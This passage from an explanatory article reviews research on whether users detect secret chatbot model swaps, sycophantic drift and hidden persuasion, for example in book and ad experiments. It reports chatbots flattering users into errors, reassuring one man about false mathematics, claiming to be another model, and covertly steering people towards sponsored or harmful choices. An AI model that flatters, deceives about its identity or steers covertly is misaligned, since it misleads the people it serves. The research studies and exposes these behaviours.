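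This is possible, but the study can't show whether it is true. An AI model assigned the scores using the researchers' own commercial tool, and the empathy scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for differences to appear. Every model also had instructions to be warm. Surge AI's human evaluators did find GPT-5 more robotic, although they tested a different version of it. The complaints about tone probably had some basis, even if "empathy" was the wrong word for what had changed.

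### Why a substitute can sound like the model it replaced

A swap in the middle of a conversation can be harder to notice than one would expect from these comparisons, because the new model also receives the earlier replies and tends to continue in their style. If the gardener's first model had written short, dry answers, a normally chatty replacement might write drier answers than usual.

Tian (2026) measured this effect in *Contagious Fingerprints* by having one model write the first four replies of a conversation and a substitute write the next four. Models have habits of wording, punctuation and layout, and software trained on enough examples can usually recognise which model wrote a text. Some resellers of access to AI models have a reason to switch models secretly, because later messages are sent with the whole conversation so far and so cost the most to process. Switching after the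 fourth reply cut the bill by 52–61%.

The software checked whether the fifth reply came from the original model. Tian set it to raise a false alarm on about 5% of that model's replies.

| Original model | Substitute | Detected in the substitute's own conversation | Detected after it took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
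| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |

The takeover lowered d′ from about 2.8 to about 1.7 for Haiku, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet. It lowered d′ much less for models substituting for Sol, so the size of the effect depends on the models involved.

Tian also measured the change in *logits*, the natural logarithm of the odds the software gives that the original model wrote a reply. Across ten pairs of models, taking over a conversation raised the score of the substitute's reply by 6.52 logits on average, which multiplies those odds by nearly 700. When another model first paraphrased the earlier replies, changing their wording but not their content, the shift shrank by 2.7 or 4.3 logits, depending on which model did the paraphrasing, so the substitute was picking up style as well as subject matter. Layout mattered most when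 the substitute came from the same company as the original model, so the formatting clues that the website's developer had to remove may partly disappear in a real swap.

The borrowed style was still present six turns after the takeover, when the shift measured 6.24 logits. In a more detailed analysis in the paper's appendix, the shift weakened over the first one or two turns but stayed above zero up to turn 12. It is unclear from these two results how much the style fades, but a user can't assume that the substitute will soon return to its own style. The shift was only about 1.5 logits when the conversation moved to an unrelated task, so changing the subject may make the difference between the models easier to notice.

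Tian tested automated identification, not people, so the percentages in the table don't show how often users would be right. Most users haven't studied thousands of labelled replies, so they may well do worse. They may do better when a substitute differs in behaviour as well as writing style, for instance by refusing to discuss something the first model had discussed freely. That may be one reason users noticed the safety routing in September.

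### Checking a suspected swap

The quickest check is to look for the model's name on the suspect reply. The menu shows which model the user selected, and in the forum complaint it still showed GPT-4o when GPT-5 had answered. A label on the reply is reasonably good evidence when it comes from the company that runs the model, but much weaker evidence when it comes from a reseller, who can forge the technical data sent with a reply. A label also can't reveal an update that keeps the old name, so a correct label would have read "GPT-4o" throughout the flattering episode of April 2025.

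Asking the chatbot which model is answering is less reliable. Turley's promise covers ChatGPT, but ChatGPT routed each message separately, so the answer might name the model that handled the question rather than the one that wrote the odd reply. With other services, the answer may be worthless. Tian found that DeepSeek's model identified itself as ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and that a hidden instruction could make every substitute identify itself as the model it had replaced.

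The user can also repeat the request in a fresh conversation, preferably several times, since replies vary. A substitute would have no earlier replies to imitate there, so its own style should show more clearly. But the original model also behaves differently without the earlier conversation. When asked for a random digit, one model that Tian tested chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations and 7 in 77% of long ones. A check that used such questions and took fresh conversations as the standard wrongly flagged that model in all long conversations and the genuine Sonnet in 28% of them. So a difference between the old conversation and a new one is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove a swap.

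A fairer comparison keeps the conversation the same. Tian's test four times sends the official model the conversation up to the suspect reply, then checks whether that reply stands out from the four answers. Over four suspect replies, the test caught 81% of substitutes and wrongly flagged about 6% of genuine conversations, at a cost of about $0.45 for Sonnet. With only one suspect reply, it can catch at most a quarter of substitutes. Users can repeat the test by hand only if they have access to a service known to run the right model, and one strange answer will seldom be enough to show that the model has changed.

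## Gradual changes of tone: noticing that the chatbot agrees too readily

A chatbot's tone can also change without a change of model, if its replies drift towards the user's opinions. This shift has no release date, and no label on a reply would reveal it, so users can notice it only by realising that the chatbot has stopped disagreeing with them.

### How far the chatbot moves, and how far users think it moved

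In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) measured such a drift and asked users about it afterwards. They recruited 266 people in the United States and assigned each person one of 50 disputed questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. About a third read a fixed statement opposing their view. The rest argued for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers instructed to start out strongly holding the opposite view. For half of these people the chatbot was *personalised*, with instructions that included details such as the person's age, job and opinions.

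On a five-point scale of agreement, the average gap between the user and the chatbot fell from 3.46 points to 1.71 with the standard chatbot, and from 3.54 to 1.65 with the personalised one. Most of this change came from the chatbots' positions, which shifted by an average of 1.19 points in the standard version and 1.48 in the personalised one. People who chatted changed their own views hardly more than people who only read the statement. On average, the chatbots moved towards the middle of the scale without crossing to the user's side.

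Some of this movement may have been reasonable, since the instructions allowed the chatbot to change its stance if the user made compelling points. The chatbot also started at one end of the scale, so it could move in only one direction. The measurement is rough, too. The researchers had the model rate its own final position, and in a check of 50 cases, its rating exactly matched the majority view of two people and a second model 66% of the time.

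A chatbot that yields to a good argument is behaving well, so it matters what kind of message changed its stance. When software sorted the users' messages by type, a change of stance followed 41% of logical arguments and 40% of emotional appeals. The sorting was imprecise and one message could contain both, but the figures do not suggest that logical arguments worked better. Changes of stance were also more common early in the conversation, so a user who becomes watchful only after an hour may have missed most of the shift.

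After the debate, participants rated how similar the AI's position had been to theirs at the start and at the end. Jiang and colleagues conclude that participants saw much less convergence than there was. This is hard to judge from the raw numbers because positions were measured on a five-point scale and similarity on a nine-point one, so the table converts each change into a share of the largest change its scale allows.

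| | Fixed statement | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual narrowing of the gap | about 0% | 44% | 47% |
| Narrowing that participants reported | 13% | 42% | 49% |
| Reported narrowing minus the 13% for the fixed statement | – | 29% | 36% |

Readers of a fixed statement reported some narrowing of the gap between positions, even though the statement couldn't change. These reports can be treated as false alarms, which the questions may have caused by hinting that positions had changed. After subtracting them, users still reported about two thirds of the real convergence with the standard chatbot and three quarters with the personalised one. People apparently notice much of this kind of shift when a survey asks them to compare the end of a conversation with its beginning. But these questions didn't ask who had moved, and someone who notices a chatbot moving towards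 their view may simply conclude that they argued well.

Participants did not rate the personalised chatbot as more sycophantic. On a nine-point scale, the standard version averaged 4.60 and the personalised one 4.39, a difference well within chance. This is weaker evidence that users miss sycophancy than it seems, because they had little to detect. The personalised chatbot had moved only 0.29 points further than the standard one, and a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. A fairer test would have included a chatbot that did not change its position.

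### Agreement that spoils the work

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) compared two chatbots that differed much more. Each of 24 students repaired two programs for training a machine-learning model, one with the help of a highly sycophantic chatbot and the other with a less sycophantic one. Each program contained four planted errors. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a note describing what the student had misunderstood. The sycophantic chatbot was instructed to go along with the misunderstanding, while the other had no such instruction and tended to correct it.

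Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the model's score with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They spent more of their time following bad advice with the sycophantic chatbot, although they had asked both chatbots similar questions.

In interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five mentioned a difference unrelated to agreement, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. Only seven (29%) described the sycophancy, for example by saying that one chatbot reinforced their ideas or offered no alternatives. With so few students, the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 51%. Nobody used the same chatbot twice, so it is unknown how often students would report a difference when there was none, and some of the five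 may have been describing ordinary variation between replies.

Several students noticed that they got less help from the sycophantic chatbot but blamed themselves. One thought they had asked it irrelevant questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. Even a student who saw that it had merely validated their ideas added that "it could have been the way I prompted". People in the choice-blindness experiments similarly blamed themselves when they assumed they had pressed the wrong key. The students were partly right, since the two chatbots behaved much alike when a question contained no misunderstanding.

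The students' ratings show that they noticed the difference to some extent. They rated the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and they believed that their program had improved more with it. Yet they rated the sycophantic chatbot about equally helpful and reliable, even though they had experienced worse results with it.

Knowing about sycophancy didn't help much either. When the interviewer raised the subject, 12 students described everyday chatbots that gave inconsistent answers in order to agree with them. Only four of those 12 had identified the sycophantic chatbot in the experiment. Neither how often students used chatbots nor how much they knew about machine learning predicted who noticed it.

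### Agreement about personal conflicts

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly gets no feedback like the score that a faulty program produces. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot had instructions to treat the person's behaviour either as justified or as unjustified.

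People whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right than people whose chatbot did not, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Some participants in both groups wrote afterwards that their chatbot was objective or fair, at about the same rate.

That similarity is weak evidence about whether people noticed, because the reflections were open-ended and people could have doubted the chatbot's objectivity without writing about it. The ratings are better evidence. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, for both its competence and its integrity, and rated its replies 9% higher in quality. Anyone who realised that it would back them whatever they had done should have trusted its verdict less. However, some of the gap may be due to the other chatbot, which was instructed to find fault, and people may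 have resented unfair criticism. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the version published in *Science* in 2026, extends the work to three experiments with 2,405 people, who again trusted and preferred the sycophantic models.

The clue in the sycophantic chatbot's text was that it mentioned the other person in the conflict, and what that person might have thought, less often than the critical chatbot did. But someone absorbed in their own side of a quarrel would find it hard to notice how little is said about the other side.

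### The accurate chatbot gets the worst ratings

Cheng and colleagues compared two extremes, while Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also tested a model without special instructions. They had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate test, they measured how often each version still answered factual questions correctly after a simulated user had repeatedly pushed for a different answer. In another, they described the same dispute to each version twice, once from each side, and counted how often it cleared both people of blame.

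| Version of the chatbot | Right answers after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the accuracy-first version (five-point scale) | Cleared both sides of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | – | 19.4% |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | +0.64 | 24.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 | 40.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 | 62.7% |

Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They also trusted it less than the ordinary model (3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26). Their ratings of the ordinary model and the strongly sycophantic one did not clearly differ, even though the sycophantic model ended up with wrong answers to more than nine in ten questions under pressure.

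A company could not have told from these satisfaction ratings which version gives way under pressure. OpenAI ran into the same problem with its flattering update of GPT-4o, which test users seemed to like. The results don't show that people like wrong answers, because the participants never saw the factual test and a question about the four-day week has no correct answer. The versions also differed in warmth, so people may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner more than its disagreement.

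### Why agreement is hard to notice

Being told by a chatbot that they are right feels much the same to people whether or not they are. Undeserved agreement doesn't give them a reason to check, as disagreement does by showing that somebody must be mistaken. In signal detection terms, deserved and undeserved agreement leave similar impressions, so people's sensitivity (d′) to the difference is low, however willing they are to complain.

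People also seem to judge a chatbot's bias partly by how far its views are from their own. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. If the same is true when a chatbot changes during a conversation, users might complain of bias more if it becomes more independent than if it becomes more flattering.

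The same experiments separated two parts of sycophancy and found that validation made the conversations enjoyable, while a one-sided selection of facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. A user who learns to discount compliments is therefore watching for the part that has less influence on their attitudes. Some users already skip the praise at the start of a reply, but this doesn't help them notice facts that the chatbot has left out.

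A one-sided selection of true statements can mislead. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, in which people must discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Wason's original starts with 2-4-6, which fits the rule. Most people guess something like "even numbers going up by two" and try examples such as 8-10-12. These also fit, so people grow confident in their guess, but the rule is "any increasing numbers". Only an example that breaks their guess, such as 1-2-7, can show them that it is too narrow.

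Batista and Griffiths had 557 people try to discover the rule behind a puzzle with AI agents that gave different kinds of feedback. An unmodified model made people less likely to discover the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. When the feedback came from an unbiased sample of examples that fitted the true rule, people discovered it five times as often. Fact-checking the chatbot's individual examples would not have exposed the problem, because the bias was in which examples people received.

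Users also have no disagreeing version to compare with, and the chatbots they are used to already agree readily. Naveed and Fain's ordinary model sided with the user's stated opinion in 72–80% of test questions, where 50% would be neutral. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models accounts of conflicts in which readers of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. A user who has talked only to chatbots like these may think this much agreement is normal, and would notice only a marked increase.

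### Users who did catch it

Many people nevertheless notice sycophancy without a researcher's help. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They read part of this material closely to learn how people had detected sycophancy.

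Some users reacted to stock phrases, such as a reply that opened by calling an ordinary question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Others put the same request to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise, or they looked the matter up in books and search engines. Some asked a question twice with different wording and saw the answer change to suit the wording. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up business proposed ideas they knew to be bad, and ChatGPT supported those too. Others pretended to be a different person to see whether its judgement changed.

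Most of these methods give users either a second answer or a case where they already know the right one, which the participants in the experiments lacked. Phrase-spotting provides neither and is probably the least reliable method, since a chatbot can praise a question and then answer it honestly. Some users also took closing offers such as "Would you like me to..." as a sign of people-pleasing, though these may just be a fixed habit.

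Like the complaints about model swaps, these posts can't show how often users notice sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues found them by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, and they chose this forum because it had more posts on the subject than similar forums. The search misses users who received the same kind of replies and liked them. The researchers also couldn't see the conversations behind most of the posts, so they couldn't tell how many of the accusations were correct.

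Comparisons from memory are especially doubtful. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o was objective and that versions after May agreed too much. If they meant April 2025, that was the month when OpenAI released its notoriously flattering version. Later versions may also have been too agreeable, but the user's memory of an objective April release would probably be wrong.

Not everyone who noticed the sycophancy objected to it. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about it and 10% expressed positive ones, by a rough count based on word lists. Some users valued the support during trauma or isolation. Others gave ChatGPT standing instructions to challenge them, switched chatbots, or stopped discussing personal matters with ChatGPT. One person described losing all motivation for a project after concluding that their confidence in it had come from flattery.

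### What happens over weeks

Most of these experiments lasted less than two hours, and people might recognize flattery given more time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth group had none.

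People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood as the weeks passed. Its memory was wiped after every conversation, so this growing feeling must have come largely from the users rather than from the chatbot getting to know them. By the end they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people than the neutral group (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not become more certain of their views than the neutral group, so the harm that Cheng and colleagues found in single conversations did not accumulate in every respect.

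At the end, Ibrahim and colleagues asked these participants how far the chatbot had validated and challenged them, and the answers matched the version each group had used. People can evidently recognise validation when asked about it directly, but they may still not regard it as a fault.

A separate experiment supports this. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three chatbots, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with; 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore doubt that offering users a choice of styles would protect them. However, each trial lasted only three exchanges, and nobody told the participants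 how sycophancy can affect their judgement.

### A three-week conversation

A chatbot can mislead a user over a long conversation even if the user keeps questioning it. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported one such case in *The New York Times* in August 2025. Over three weeks that May, and some 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, to believe he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He asked it more than 50 times whether this was real, and it kept reassuring him. He stopped believing it after he described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at close to zero.

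Brooks was suspicious, but he raised his doubts with the same chatbot that had prompted them, and each time its answer was based on a conversation full of its own enthusiastic replies. Gemini received a fresh description without that history. The fresh start probably mattered more than the change of model, because when the reporters had Gemini and Claude continue the original conversation from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Tian's experiments on model swaps also suggest this, since a model that takes over a conversation picks up some of its style.

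*The echo chamber in your pocket*, an article from the United Nations University, describes a mathematical model in which a chatbot's agreement can convince even an ideal reasoner of something false. The simulated user adjusts every belief exactly as the evidence warrants. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the user becomes more confident and suggests a bolder version, which the chatbot also affirms. The model shows that this spiral doesn't require gullibility or poor reasoning, but it can't be used to estimate how often it happens to real users.

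### Putting the case from the other side

A user can check whether a chatbot is agreeing too readily by opening a new conversation and describing the same dispute as the other person would. Suppose a gardener's mint has spread under the fence, and the chatbot has assured him that his neighbour is making a fuss about nothing. In the new conversation he writes as the neighbour, says that mint the man next door planted along the fence is now coming up in the lawn, and asks who is in the wrong. If the chatbot now blames the gardener, its answer depends on who is asking, and he should disregard both verdicts.

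The check works only if both accounts contain the same facts. If the gardener makes his neighbour sound unreasonable, the chatbot may side against the neighbour for good reason. He should turn off any memory of past conversations. He should also ask for a plain verdict before the explanation, because a contradiction is easy to miss when both answers are vague. Naveed and Fain's ordinary model avoided direct disagreement in 81% of its replies to personal questions and statements.

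The last column of the table above shows how often this check would expose a problem. Across 1,591 pairs of accounts, the strongly sycophantic version cleared both sides in 62.7% of disputes, and the accuracy-first version did so in 19.4%. Treating these as a hit rate and a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.2, so the check is fairly good at telling these two versions apart. It barely separates the ordinary model from the accuracy-first one, with a d′ of about 0.2. Even the strongly sycophantic version would pass more than a third of the time, so one consistent verdict is only weak evidence that a chatbot isn't sycophantic. A contradiction is more useful, because it shows that the verdict in that dispute is unreliable, however the chatbot behaves in general.

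The gardener can also check whether the long conversation caused the agreement by presenting his own side in a new chat, or preferably several. If the new replies are clearly less favourable to him than the old one, the chatbot has probably drifted towards his view. If they are just as favourable, and the chatbot also approves of the neighbour's version, it was too agreeable from the start.

When the user asks about a plan or a piece of writing, there is no opposing party, but he can change the opinion he gives with it. A gardener could ask about planting mint among the vegetables, once as his own favourite idea and once as a neighbour's idea that he thinks is foolish. He should expect some difference in warmth. Among the comparisons that showed any difference, the ordinary model's feedback became more positive in 95% when Naveed and Fain's simulated user said they really liked a text, and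 in 2% when the user said they disliked it. Even the accuracy-first version showed a gap, of 65% to 7%. The gardener should therefore ignore the tone and compare the substance, such as whether both answers warn him that mint spreads.

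## Persuasion: noticing that the chatbot is steering a choice or an opinion

Whereas a sycophantic chatbot gives way to the user, one with a hidden aim is set up to steer the user towards a product, decision or opinion that someone else has picked. Researchers can study this fairly directly by giving a chatbot an aim, hiding it from participants and counting how many choose what it promotes. The chatbots in their experiments generally had the aim from the start, so participants had no earlier neutral replies to compare with. The results therefore show how often people notice that a chatbot is biased, but not how often they notice it becoming biased. People might do better if the bias began partway through, because they could compare the new replies with earlier ones.

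### The book-shopping experiment

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the most informative of these. Participants chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles and expected to receive it. Whenever they asked the chatbot for suggestions, it fetched the five closest matches, including one that the software had picked at random to be sponsored. The sponsored book was therefore no better a match, on average, than the other four, and someone choosing at random would pick it 20% of the time.

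About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

- **Search page:** an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top.
- **Neutral chatbot:** a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- **Strong persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to push people towards the sponsored book and never to mention that it was sponsored.
- **Labelled persuasion:** a chatbot that also pushed the sponsored books, but with a warning to participants that it would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
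- **Concealed persuasion:** a chatbot with instructions to persuade so subtly that people would not notice any bias.

The chatbots ran on five leading models, and none of the models was clearly more persuasive than the others.

Afterwards the researchers asked everyone whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. People who said yes then picked the books they thought the system had favoured, from a list of everything it had recommended. The main detection score was the percentage of those picks that really were sponsored, and people who said no scored zero. The score under strong persuasion was 17.9%. This score combines noticing bias with identifying the sponsored books, so the table reports the two separately.

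| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported bias | Sponsored share of the books they named | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | – |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | – |
| Strong persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 0.48 |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 0.99 |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 0.19 |

The d′ column uses the 10.7% of people who reported bias in the neutral chatbot as the false alarm rate, although some of them may have noticed that it put the sponsored books first. If they had all been guessing, about 20% of the books they named would have been sponsored. In fact 37.6% were, which is what we would expect if roughly a fifth of them had noticed the placement and the rest were guessing. Excluding that fifth raises the d′ for strong persuasion from 0.48 to about 0.6, while using the search page as the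 comparison instead lowers it to 0.43. By any of these figures, people were only modestly able to tell strong persuasion from mere placement.

Even when the chatbot was hiding its intentions, the few people who noticed bias could usually name the right books.

### What the labels changed

The warning and the labels raised the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 39.9%. We can't infer much about perception from this increase, because the labels told people which books the chatbot was promoting. More surprisingly, the other 60% said they had noticed no bias, despite the labels and the warning that the chatbot would promote certain books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels without connecting them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have felt that openly declared promotion isn't bias, in which case the question failed to count people who understood what the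 chatbot was doing.

The labels had less effect on what people chose. With labels, the share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower than under strong persuasion without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty ranges from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so the experiment doesn't prove that labels are useless. But more than half of the participants who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book. Such labels are a mild form of *intent disclosure* (telling users what the chatbot has been instructed to achieve). The chatbots sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

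### What concealment cost

Persuasion was harder to notice when the chatbot was told to hide it. Only 14.6% of people reported bias, not clearly more than the 10.7% who reported it with the neutral chatbot. But this chatbot also persuaded far fewer people.

Compared with the neutral chatbot, strong persuasion led about 34 more people in every 100 to choose a sponsored book and about 12 more to report bias. Concealed persuasion led about 14 more to choose a sponsored book and 4 more to report bias. Both versions produced roughly one extra report of bias for every three extra choices of a sponsored book. These figures are rough, especially the 4, but they suggest that the concealed version escaped notice largely because it persuaded fewer people.

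The text of the conversations supports this. With strong persuasion, the chatbot wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, compared with only 29 more with concealment. When concealing, it also did less to connect the sponsored book to the user's stated tastes. Differences of this kind statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap in sales between the two versions.

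A business could still find concealment attractive if it can accept smaller gains per customer. The chatbot that hid its persuasion sold sponsored books to 40.7% of people, compared with 26.8% for the neutral one, and few customers would have had anything to complain about.

### What there was to see

The best predictors of a sale were the caveats that the chatbot attached to books that weren't sponsored and the flat, perfunctory way in which it described them. People watching for a sales pitch would probably look for gushing praise, but the strongly persuasive chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and hardly any of the others. The praise was so common that it couldn't explain why only some conversations ended in a sale. The caveats and flat descriptions may not have caused the sales, because the chatbot chose its own methods in each conversation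 and may have adapted them to people who were already easy to persuade.

The gardener might face something similar with his raised-bed kit. A chatbot could spend a warm paragraph on the kit, then add that he could also build a bed from planks, "though they do tend to rot". The remark about planks is true, so to spot the steering he would have to notice how short it is and wonder why the chatbot didn't mention that planks are cheap and last for years.

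Fact-checking would not have exposed much of the persuasion either. Demonstrably false claims in favour of a book were only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. Plausible-sounding claims that nobody could verify from the catalogue, such as those about a book's cultural importance, were 43 points more common.

### Learning the truth afterwards

People can also resist persuasion later, by changing their minds after they find out about it. Salvi and colleagues tested this by offering participants a $1 bonus in exchange for their book, then repeating the offer after explaining the experiment and revealing which books had been sponsored.

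After strong persuasion, 37.6% of people kept their book, and 32.4% still chose to keep it once the experiment had been explained to them. Of the roughly 152 people who had kept theirs, 26 gave it up for the dollar after the explanation, while five people switched the other way. Among people who had used the search page, the share keeping the book fell by only 1.2 percentage points. In the group that saw labels, it fell by 5 points, much as in the other persuaded groups, even though these people had known about the sponsorship all along. The researchers think this group learned something from the explanation that the labels had not included, since it described the experiment as a study of AI persuasion. People may also have inferred from it how a manipulated person ought to react.

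The large majority who stood by their choice may have had only weak preferences, although Salvi and colleagues take their consistency as a sign that the chatbot had created real conviction. Roughly two thirds of people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so many of them can't have cared much which book they had chosen. Weak preferences are easy to steer, and people have little reason to be vigilant about them. Someone buying a car or choosing a pension might watch the chatbot more closely, but an experiment with books can't show whether they would.

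### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, studied advertisements in chatbot conversations that had nothing to do with shopping, where people have less reason to expect a sales pitch. They asked 179 people to use a chatbot for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter, supposedly to test its personality. Some used an ordinary chatbot. For others, the chatbot guessed their interests from the conversation and worked a suitable brand into its answers, with or without a small "Sponsored" link underneath.

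Between 67% and 88% of people in the groups that received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. Many assumed the chatbot had another reason to mention them. One person thought it mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn, which offer online courses, because they were popular and trustworthy. This is a reasonable guess, since a model without instructions to advertise will also mention well-known brands.

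About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link in the chatbot's answers said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it. When both chatbots ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, participants rated the unlabelled advertising chatbot as more credible and helpful than the one without advertisements. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. They trusted the advertising chatbot less when it carried the "Sponsored" label.

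A few people noticed the advertising because it was repeated. One complained that the chatbot had mentioned the same company three times and asked whether it was a "spokesbot". But the advertising was heavy, with nearly eight product mentions in an average conversation, and a real company could advertise much less often. Tang and colleagues also don't report how often users of the ordinary chatbot suspected advertising, which makes it impossible to compute d′. The percentages are rough because each combination of chatbot and model had only about 30 people.

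### Advice about money and feelings

A chatbot can steer people toward choices that harm them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems about purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with someone. Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones, such as buying an unnecessarily elaborate product or blaming oneself. Participants rated the solutions, discussed the problem with a chatbot and rated them again. The chatbot was neutral, had a hidden aim to promote a harmful solution, or had both that aim and a list of psychological techniques for achieving it.

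| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money:** moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| **Money:** mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Feelings:** moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| **Feelings:** mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 35.8%, for the neutral chatbot in the decisions about money, which would make the effect somewhat smaller.)

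The rows about ulterior motives are valuable because participants raised the subject in their feedback without being asked. Their remarks come closer to what a user might notice in daily life than answers to a direct question about bias. Participants made almost no such remarks when the chatbot was neutral, so the people who made them were probably responding to something real. Others may have been suspicious but not mentioned it, so these figures are best read as a minimum.

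The psychological techniques did not lead more people to harmful options, but they may have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the decisions about money, remarks about ulterior motives were twice as common when the chatbot used these techniques, but each group had only about 40 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Between 76% and 87% of participants, depending on the group, still called the manipulative chatbots helpful, compared with 87% to 98% for the neutral one.

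People mentioned ulterior motives less often in the emotional problems, and Sabour and colleagues infer that the influence there was better hidden. Another reason may be that people can easily imagine why a company would push an expensive product, but not what it would gain from encouraging someone to blame themselves. If they don't suspect a motive, they may mistake harmful advice for merely poor advice.

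### Spotting a tactic and being moved by it

Conversations collected by Shen and colleagues suggest that learning to recognise tactics such as guilt-tripping or false urgency would not tell people how far a chatbot had shifted their opinions. Participants chose an everyday question, such as whether mental health apps help people, and exchanged between five and ten messages about it with GPT-4o. For the question about apps, the chatbot's hidden aim was commercial, and the researchers measured how far people came to agree that paid tools work better than free ones.

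The manipulation scores from existing automated methods were almost unrelated to how much people's agreement changed. Shen and colleagues then had language models predict the change directly from the conversation. These predictions did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the differences between people. Some models consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it. Because the predictions came from software, they don't show how well the participants themselves could have done. Still, if a model reading the whole conversation for this purpose has trouble detecting who changed their mind, a user who notices no obvious tactics probably can't take that as a sign that their opinion wasn't influenced.

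Larger experiments by Google DeepMind had similar results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, who formed views on public policies, investments or food supplements. About a third read cards with one-sided information. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. It also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics in half of these conversations and not to deceive anyone in the other half.

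In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked for them, and 8.8% did when they had not. Both versions changed people's views more than the cards did on several measures, but they did not differ significantly from each other. In the conversations about investments and supplements, the manipulative instructions did make a difference on some measures.

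Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common tactics and are probably among the easiest to recognise, but people who encountered them were slightly less likely to adopt the chatbot's position. Disparaging other people or groups, and casting doubt on the user's surroundings, were associated with more change. These correlations don't establish cause. A chatbot may, for example, have appealed to guilt after a user had already resisted. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Still, the number of crude tactics a user has spotted may be a poor guide to how safe they are from being persuaded.

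### Readers who are looking for manipulation

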